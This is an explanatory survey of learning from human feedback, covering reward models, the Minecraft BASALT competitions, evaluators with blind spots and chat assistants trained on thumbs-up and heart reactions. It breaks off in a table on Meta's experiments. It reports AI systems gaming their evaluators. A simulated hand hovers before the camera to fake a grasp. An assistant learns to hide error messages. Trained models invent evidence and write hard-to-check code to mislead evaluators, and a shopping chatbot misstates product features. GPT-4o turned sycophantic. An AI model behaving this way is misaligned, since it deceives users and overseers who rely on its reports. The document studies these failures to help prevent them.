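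Wen and colleagues measured how reward model accuracy relates to policy quality in language models. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the true human preferences. More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the system wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward, and 0.61 when reinforcement learning changed the policy. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak. That seems too harsh for those numbers, but policies trained on similarly accurate reward models often had quite different regret.

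Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a policy extremely slowly. This happens when it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, because changing the policy then does little to raise its score.

Some errors in a reward model help the policy learn. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers that it already produces often. A reward model that wrongly scores those answers as bad can push the policy towards better ones. The effect of an error therefore also depends on the policy and the learning algorithm, so no test of the reward model alone can fully predict the result.

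### From video clips to language models

The method became far more influential in language models than in robotics. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early application in which people compared two summaries of the same online post. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the summariser to earn a high predicted reward. In 2022, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts.

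Language models use the same preference formula, but usually with one reward for a complete answer instead of a sum over many steps. This removes most of the difficulty with adding up rewards over time. The problem of stale feedback remains, because in the usual procedure people compare answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers limit the damage by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

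$$\hat{r}(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the kind of answers people judged but leaves less room for improvement.

Collecting feedback during training may require fewer comparisons than collecting it all beforehand. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their algorithm matched an offline method that used 200,000. Part of the gain came from choosing informative pairs and from a change that stopped performance from collapsing during training. A larger reward model simulated the human choices, following the Bradley-Terry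 formula exactly, so the gain might be smaller with real people, whose choices are less regular.

Some current training departs from the 2017 design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. Other methods replace the human judge with another language model, or with automatic checks where answers can be verified, as in mathematics and coding. These checks do not cover qualities like tone or helpfulness, so training for those qualities still needs human preferences.

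Recent accounts of the method's limits describe much the same failure as in Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised a language model against one reward model and used a stronger one as a stand-in for true preferences. The weaker model's score kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then fell. Over-optimised models can become repetitive or wordy. The textbook concludes that a high predicted reward is not enough, and that developers must also test the finished system with new human judgements and prompts designed to make it fail.

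The people who compare answers are often not the people who will use the system, as was true of the contractors in 2017, though some developers now learn from users' own reactions. The standard formula also assumes that everyone shares one set of preferences. Suppose a household robot's manufacturer collects comparisons from many people, and 80% of them want coffee cups cleared straight after dinner. The best-fitting reward for clearing the cups is then higher than the reward for leaving them by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. Without more information about each owner, a robot that maximises this reward clears the cups in every home, including those of the 20% who wanted them left. Researchers are developing personalised reward models that account for who gave each judgement, but these have to estimate each person's preferences from far fewer comparisons.

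## Minecraft tasks that only people can judge

Unlike the backflip, most tasks in the early work on comparisons had a hidden score. In 2021 and 2022, another group ran two competitions on tasks with no score to hide. They chose Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape made of blocks and build things from them. The competitions were the MineRL BASALT challenges, short for "Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks". Entrants got a short English description of each task, and human judges decided which agents did it best:

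| Task | What the agent had to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Explore grassland and stop inside a cave, without digging down to reach one | 3 minutes |
| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| Pen animals | Build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
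| Build a house | Add a house in the village's own style, without harming the village, then give a tour of it | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so in 2022 the "picture" was whatever the agent was looking at when it ended the attempt.

### Why a coded reward for a scenic waterfall fails

A designer might start by giving the agent a reward of 1 for emptying its water bucket, but the agent can earn that by pouring the water onto flat ground. The designer could require the water to fall from a height, but the program would have to recognise this from the screen, because the rules barred entrants from reading the game's internal data. The organisers made this rule because real-world systems have no such data. Rewarding a scenic picture is harder still. If the reward is the amount of water in the final picture, the agent does best by standing right up against the waterfall and facing it.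 Rules about distance, angle and background would add more proxies, each with its own loopholes.

The difficulty in the first task is getting a program to recognise a cave, since people mostly agree on what a cave is. Judging what is scenic is a different problem because people may disagree about it, so even a program with perfect vision would need somebody's taste to copy.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, argue that older benchmarks make learning from feedback look easier than it is, because the environment itself reveals the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play properly dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well without seeing the score. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an algorithm that gave the same reward for every step reached about a third of an expert's score, since staying upright is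 much of the task.

Christiano and colleagues had dealt with part of this problem by removing or hiding the endings. But a player can do little in an Atari game except play it, whereas a Minecraft player can dig tunnels indefinitely without ever making a waterfall.

### From paired videos to a score

If a program could score the entries, entrants could use it as their reward function. The organisers therefore accepted human evaluation as unavoidable, despite its problems. They ran the agents in test worlds and showed each judge two videos of the same task from the same starting point. The judge chose the better one or called a draw.

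A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Beating a strong agent raises the estimate more than beating a weak one. To combine the four tasks, the organisers rescaled each rating $x$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. Dividing by at least 1 stops trivial differences from deciding the result. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, an agent rated 0.2 above the mean scores 0.2 instead of 1. The scores are relative to the group, so they cannot be compared between years.

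Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the 2022 results. The two human players were experts from among the organisers:

| Agent or player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger human | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Weaker human | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
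| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp trailed the weaker human by more than it led the baseline. The 2021 contest was closer at the top, where the first three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, concede that a second round of judging might have ranked those three differently.

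### Scripts and demonstrations

The organisers wanted to promote learning from human feedback, in a broad sense that included demonstrations. But they let entrants use almost any method, and the winners used very little evaluative feedback.

Team KAIROS won in 2021 with an agent that used a hand-written program to switch between subtasks. An image classifier, trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures, identified what was in view. The agent learned to navigate from demonstrations, and engineers scripted most of its other behaviour. In the cave task, for example, the agent ended the attempt when the classifier labelled its location as a cave with high confidence. The second-placed team, obsidian, used only imitation.

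GoUp won in 2022 with a similar mixture. The team labelled about 26,000 images to train detectors for caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Its agent moved around using a version of VPT, an OpenAI model trained on human play. Scripts then built the house's pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the human had done next. The third team, voggite, improved on the imitation baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring water.

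Someone who can't program could label a picture "cave", and the label conveys part of the objective. But it only shows the agent what a cave looks like, and is not a judgment of anything the agent has done.

Comparisons did poorly where teams tried them. NotYourRL, which placed third in 2021, lacked time to collect human comparisons, so it generated them by rule. It ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out. The model may have learned to tell humans from agents without learning what makes a good waterfall.

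KAIROS returned in 2022 with a method that combined demonstrations with comparisons people made between videos of the agent. It scored slightly below the imitation baseline, as did KABasalt, which also aimed to learn from comparisons. Both won research prizes for their ideas.

In the comments on the competition's announcement, *BASALT*, a reader suggested that hand-written rules might be enough for tasks this simple. An organiser bet that they would not be enough, unless a team put in so much effort that learning from demonstrations would have been faster. The reader was right that rules would be competitive, since they helped win both contests, but the winners were still far from solving the tasks.

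### Feedback needs something to judge

The two weak entries leave open whether comparisons can teach these tasks. KABasalt spent much of its effort on getting incompatible software to work together. When the organisers retrained the finalists, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing on one graphics card across all four tasks. Christiano and colleagues had needed about five hours of comparisons for a single Atari game.

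A more basic obstacle is that a trainer can only choose between things the agent does. An agent that presses random keys will almost never pour water off a cliff and then turn round to look at it. The 2021 imitation baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one, probably because pouring was a tiny fraction of the actions in the demonstrations. Someone comparing two of its attempts would usually find no waterfall in either. A robot learning a backflip, by contrast, tips backwards now and then, and the trainer can prefer those attempts.

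The judges had this problem too. In 2021 they called 80% of the pairs a draw. That fell to between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task, probably partly because the agents were better. But the organisers had also changed the judges, from a small group of contractors to Mechanical Turk workers.

Evaluative feedback therefore looks more useful for refining a competent agent than for teaching a long task from scratch. This is a serious limit for end users. Anyone who plays Minecraft can judge a waterfall, but the successful entries also needed programmers, large sets of demonstrations, or both. The organisers paid contractors $20 an hour to record most of the demonstrations.

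### The judges' instructions

In BASALT, a good waterfall was by definition one that the judges preferred. Shah and colleagues acknowledged in their proposal that judges might overlook important features or give weight to unimportant ones. They did not consider this a major problem for the competition, because entrants were supposed to satisfy the judges, not the organisers. They added that in real applications someone would have to check that the judges' opinions reflected real value.

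The judges' instructions were therefore part of the task. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset that includes these instructions, the 2022 judgements and 361 hours of human demonstrations. Judges needed a strong record on Mechanical Turk and a score of at least 65% on a short Minecraft quiz. They read a description of the task, answered specific questions about the two videos, chose the better player overall, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters.

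The specific questions broke a vague aim into parts. For the animal pen, most were about checkable facts, such as whether the pen had a gate. For the house, most were about quality or taste, including which house looked better. Judges also had to say which player seemed more human-like and, for the waterfall, which moved more efficiently, though neither was a requirement in the task descriptions. These questions came before the overall verdict on the form, so they may have influenced it.

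The judges' form also differed from what entrants had read. In 2022 an agent took its picture by pressing the escape key, but the judges' description still mentioned throwing a snowball, the method used in 2021. This probably did little harm, because judges also answered a separate question about whether the video ended on a waterfall the player had made. For the house, entrants learned that the organisers preferred slight deviations from the village's existing houses. The judges' description left this out, and one question was which house better matched the village's style. An original design that the organisers would have liked could therefore have lost to a plain copy.

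### Agreement between judges, and what they could not see

The dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges, after the organisers removed 417 poor answers (about one in eight). BEDD does not report how often two judges agreed on the same pair of videos, a notable omission when judges define success. The large gap between the humans and the agents suggests that judges agreed on the easy cases, but it is unknown whether they agreed about beauty.

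GoUp made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but judges rated its choice of location and its pictures much lower. Asking the judges specific questions revealed this difference, which a yes-or-no test for a waterfall would have missed.

A video shows only what the player looks at, so a judge could miss a broken fence or an escaped animal behind the player. The organisers allowed for this in the house task by asking for a tour of every wall and the roof. This helps, but the agent still controls the camera, and agents can learn to mislead the people who judge them.

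The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes, but judges took about five on average. For houses, they took a little over six minutes to review two videos and fill in a form, which is less than the average time a human demonstrator spent building one house. Some attempts may have been short, but many judges probably skipped parts of the longer videos.

Even BEDD uses a proxy where human judgement would have cost too much. It counts a demonstration as successful if the player ended the attempt by hand, which gives a success rate of 95%. That rule would count an accidental exit after two seconds as a success. It would also miss some of the players who, in 67 recordings, found a cave and then kept exploring.

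### Current agents and automatic judges

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tested a new agent, Mirror, in the 11 worlds that BASALT used for judging in 2022. One part of Mirror is a video model, trained on recordings of people playing. It generates a short clip of what should happen next. The other part works out which keys and mouse movements would make that happen, and learns this by trying. After five hours of play it achieved these success rates:

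| Task | Mirror | Best other learned agent | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Agents that learn their behaviour have come close to people at finding caves, but in this comparison none could build a pen or a house. A version of Mirror that also learned from recorded key presses reached 91% on caves and 45% on waterfalls. With only 11 worlds, that is one more success on each task than Mirror had without the key presses. Mirror uses no reward function or evaluative feedback and learns the objective only from demonstrations.

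Ryu and colleagues also replaced the judges' preferences with what they call objective criteria. A waterfall counts if the agent pours the water and ends the attempt with the waterfall in view. This makes the results easier to compare, but the waterfall no longer has to be beautiful. Under these criteria, GoUp's scripts come close to the human success rate on houses, although the 2022 judges placed its houses far below the humans'.

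Other recent benchmarks have also moved away from human judges. *OpenHA* (2025) reports success rates on more than 800 hand-checked Minecraft tasks, and *MineCEraft* (2026) uses fixed rules to grade structures that language models build.

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) keeps open-ended tasks, such as decorating a cave, but uses an AI model that can interpret images as the judge. The model first writes criteria for the task, then scores frames from the video against them. Its assessments matched human ratings 91.5% of the time, at about an eighth of the cost. The agents tested had improved at completing tasks but remained weak at creativity and at recognising their own mistakes.

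This kind of judge weakens the organisers' original assumption that any automatic measure would probably need a formal specification. It can also serve as a reward function, which Zheng and colleagues built their software to support. Training on its scores would carry the usual risk of reward hacking.

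## Evaluators who approve work that is wrong

The judges of the Minecraft videos could not see behind the player. Any trainer can have a blind spot like this, even one who understands the task well and answers honestly. If bad work looks good to the trainer, they approve it, and a system trained on that approval may learn to produce more of it.

### A hand in front of the camera

In the best-known case, which OpenAI described in 2017, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object instead of grasping it.

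The evaluators wanted a real grasp and reported what they saw, but they could judge only from the picture, where a hovering hand looked much the same as a grasping one. Anyone who approved of grasping therefore approved of hovering too. Even if the robot's own sensors could distinguish the two, these labels would have trained the reward model to treat them alike. Hovering is presumably also easier to learn, since the hand doesn't have to hold anything.

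More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the reward model's error. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. In Pong, by contrast, further comparisons alone could correct the endless rallies, because a viewer could see that nobody was scoring.

### Random slips, bias and missing information

A *random slip* is an accident, such as pressing the wrong button. *Bias* is a consistent misjudgement of something the evaluator can see, such as a preference for confident or long-winded answers. With *missing information*, the evaluator may judge well but cannot see something they need to know.

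A made-up example shows why the difference matters. A robot tidies ten rooms a day. Policy A tidies each room properly 80% of the time. Policy B never enters the tenth room and uses the time it saves to reach 85% in the other nine, so its true success rate is 76.5%. One owner checks every room but records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random. Another makes no slips but never looks in the tenth room and assumes that it is tidy:

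| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms really tidy | 80% | 76.5% |
| Approval with 10% random error | 74% | 71.2% |
| Approval with a 10% blind spot | 82% | 86.5% |

The careless owner still ranks the policies correctly. The owner with the blind spot prefers policy B, the worse one, although they misjudge only 2% of policy A's rooms and 10% of policy B's. More data helps the careless owner. After 10,000 verdicts on each policy, the typical sampling error in the gap between them is about 0.6 percentage points, well below the gap of 2.8. The same amount of data from the owner with the blind spot would favor the wrong policy just as clearly.

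Random slips have a limit too. If the owner records a fraction $\varepsilon$ of verdicts wrongly and a fraction $p$ of the rooms is tidy, the approval rate is

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

When evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, a real difference between policies looks a fifth smaller in their feedback, and at 50% it disappears. Wu (2026) found the same limit with language models in *Aligning to Illusions*. When half the labels were corrupted, picking answers by the reward model's score was no better than picking at random. The scores kept rising anyway, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the problem.

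Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that trainers answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption doesn't account for information the trainers can't see or correct their biases, and adding more voters doesn't remove a bias they all share. A designer who knows about a bias can sometimes remove it, for example by comparing only answers of similar length. Missing information is harder to correct for afterwards, because the labels don't show what the trainers couldn't see.

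### How training finds the blind spot

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what a system learns from a trainer who sees only part of what happened. They assume that the trainer forms a belief about the rest and judges accordingly. If the same events always look the same to the trainer, then even with unlimited comparisons the system learns to maximise

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

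Here $s$ is what happened and $O(s)$ is what the trainer saw of it. $B$ is the probability the trainer gives to each possible explanation $s'$, and $G$ is the true return. The formula measures how good the events look to the trainer, which can differ from how good they are.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation works half the time. Success is worth 1, a failure with an error message is worth −1, and a hidden failure, which is harder to fix, is worth −2. Leaving errors visible is then worth 0 on average, and hiding them is worth −0.5.

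A hidden failure leaves no message in the log, so the user assigns it probability $p$ and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. Hiding errors therefore looks worth $0.5 - p$. If $p$ is below 0.5, this looks better than installing openly, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors.

A more suspicious user would remove that incentive but might create another. In a second example, a user who distrusts a silent log rewards the assistant for printing pages of detail the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when training picks a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must differ from a truly best policy that looks worse in at least one of two ways. Either the trainer overestimates it more, or it gives up some real value and the trainer underestimates it less. The proof doesn't require the system to intend anything.

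### Readers and programmers under time pressure

A time limit can hide information from evaluators as effectively as a camera angle can. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), tested this with people. The paper was published at a conference in 2025 and became a standard citation for the danger that evaluators will approve work that is wrong, though later research has weakened part of its case.

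In the reading task, a language model received a long passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to choose one answer and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after feedback training.

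Wen and colleagues trained one version of the reading model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
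| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed. In one of the reading set-ups, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed, which random mistakes alone could not cause. They also weren't making less effort, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests.

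The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on tests, and some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

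### Doubts about the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The model being trained saw only a shortened passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to determine the answer. When they reran the original set-up, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

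Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model and its reasoning but shortened the passages again, as in the original experiment, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the reward hacking.

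The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. When they checked the programming task, they found cut-off problem descriptions in roughly a third of cases. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues defend the missing passage as a realistic way to simulate people who have no time to check a long article, and say that many companies have to shorten texts.

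The critique seems right about ordinary training, since a competent developer would try to give both models the text they need. But a reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as the evaluators who watched the robot hand. The reading experiment still demonstrates well what happens when the judge lacks information, though it is a poor estimate of how often that happens in practice.

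Other evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside faulty experiments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports that AI reviewers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that feedback training raised the share of answers rated perfect to more than 80%, while misleading statements became more common.

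### More time, more eyes and AI assistance

The correct answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so more time would probably have helped those evaluators. More time helps less when evaluators also lack expertise. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each program but caught far fewer of the bugs than AI critics did, and some reviewers did not know the software libraries involved.

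Adding raters removes some errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so many of the mistakes must have been shared or concentrated on difficult sentences.

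AI assistance doesn't always make evaluators more accurate, and much depends on what they are shown. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was 87.7% accurate and had people rate only the sentences on which its confidence was low. Showing raters search results and quotations from sources raised their individual accuracy on those sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. The best combination of AI verdicts and human votes reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

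*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains on a broader set of questions. Combining people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the model alone. On questions where the model was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. They did not get significantly better at catching the model's mistakes. AI critics can also mislead evaluators by inventing bugs, although McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone.

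Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose reinterpreting the feedback without trying to change the evaluator. If the software accounted for the evaluator's belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could credit the approval to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and colleagues had earlier tried a simple version on four toy problems, and it found the best action in three. But the method requires a model of what each person believes, and even a perfect model can leave some of what they value undetermined. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the user's choices cannot show how they value the two cases separately.

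### Waiting for the outcome

Some failures become obvious later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping chatbot that could see product details hidden from the customer. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the product met their needs. Two hundred people then tried the chatbots:

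| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Customers could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings could earn approval by claiming that a television had a feature it lacked, but the one trained on later ratings had little to gain from this because the customer would soon discover that the claim was false.

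The 200 people tested only the finished chatbots. During training, another language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do little harm as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. That condition can plausibly be met for a television's resolution, but it is much harder to meet for advice whose effects unfold over years.

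### What an owner could do at home

The easiest remedy for an end user is probably to see more of the robot's work. The owner of the tidying robot can open the tenth door, and a second camera would show dishes on the floor. Occasional checks can be enough, depending on how the owner scores the room on the other days. If they assume the room is tidy whenever they don't look, they have to look on more than 56% of days before policy A scores higher. If they leave the room unscored on those days, far fewer checks are needed, because every score they give is accurate. The robot must not be able to predict the checks, and the software must still count the tenth room as a full tenth of the job.

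Letting evaluators answer "can't tell" helps only with blind spots they know about. The people watching the robot hand could have given that answer, but they thought they could tell. Asking evaluators to review their past verdicts is unlikely to help much either. Wu secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

Owners have one advantage over paid evaluators, since they live with the results. A contractor who approves a photograph of a bare table never learns where the dishes went, but the owner finds them the next morning. To learn from the owner's complaint, the system must be able to link it to the previous night's job. TAMER and COACH cannot do this because they credit each button press to the last few seconds of behaviour.

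Longer inspections are less realistic, since people buy such a robot to save time. An owner could more easily ask a second AI system to check the work, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest asking it for photographs or sources rather than a verdict. An owner who cannot read code would still struggle to use evidence that a program is faulty.

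## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions

Many chat assistants let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Unlike the contractors who compared clips of simulated robots, these users are judging answers to their own questions, so nobody has to explain the task to them. But they usually react within moments, before they can know whether the advice was any good, and most are not trying to teach the system anything. After OpenAI and Meta trained assistants on such reactions, OpenAI's became more flattering and Meta's began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations.

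### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*: it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

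OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and does not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how training used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but each may have contributed once OpenAI combined them.

Before the launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

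The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because thumbs ratings were one of its measures. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do well in a test that counts those ratings. The testers had a different standard in mind because they knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

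### How several small changes can tip the balance

The formula for a partly spurious reward in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, $r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$, suggests how changes that look harmless separately could cause this together. Here the spurious feature $s$ is flattery, and a lower $\alpha$ gives it more weight against true quality, $q$. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer points out the flaws ($q = 0.8$, $s = 0.1$), while a flattering one praises the idea and mentions the flaws only in passing ($q = 0.5$, $s = 0.9$):

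| $\alpha$ | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The two answers earn the same reward when $\alpha$ is 8/11, or about 0.73. Below that, the flattering answer earns more. Suppose that $\alpha$ starts at 0.9 and that each of three changes lowers it by 0.06. After any one change it is 0.84, and after any two it is 0.78, so the honest answer still earns more. All three together lower it to 0.72, and the flattering answer then earns more, which a developer who tested each change separately would not have discovered.

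Even a modest error in the reward can lead to near-constant flattery if the training is strong, which happens when $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is small. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. When $\alpha = 0.6$, the flattering answer has a reward 0.14 higher than the other answer. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model flatters 53% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, 80% of the time at 0.1, and almost always at 0.02.

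This may explain the GPT-4o update, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy is observational. This evidence often doesn't show whether the cause is the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or both together.

### Training on hearts

Meta deliberately varied the weight of a user signal, which makes its effect easier to isolate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) begin by criticising the usual method, in which paid annotators judge answers by following written guidelines. They argue that annotators represent users poorly, because users have their own goals, circumstances and values, and that the usual method therefore optimises preferences that researchers have defined.

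The researchers turned instead to the heart, or "Love" reaction, which users of Meta's chatbot give to about one message in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, 10% of which had one. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even though most users who gave no heart had probably never considered giving one.

These reactions come from separate conversations, so the reward model isn't trained on pairs of answers to the same question. To measure the effect of this, the researchers took an existing set of comparisons, kept one answer at random from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the full pairs.

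They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. All three used the same weights for two rewards based on annotators' judgements, 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
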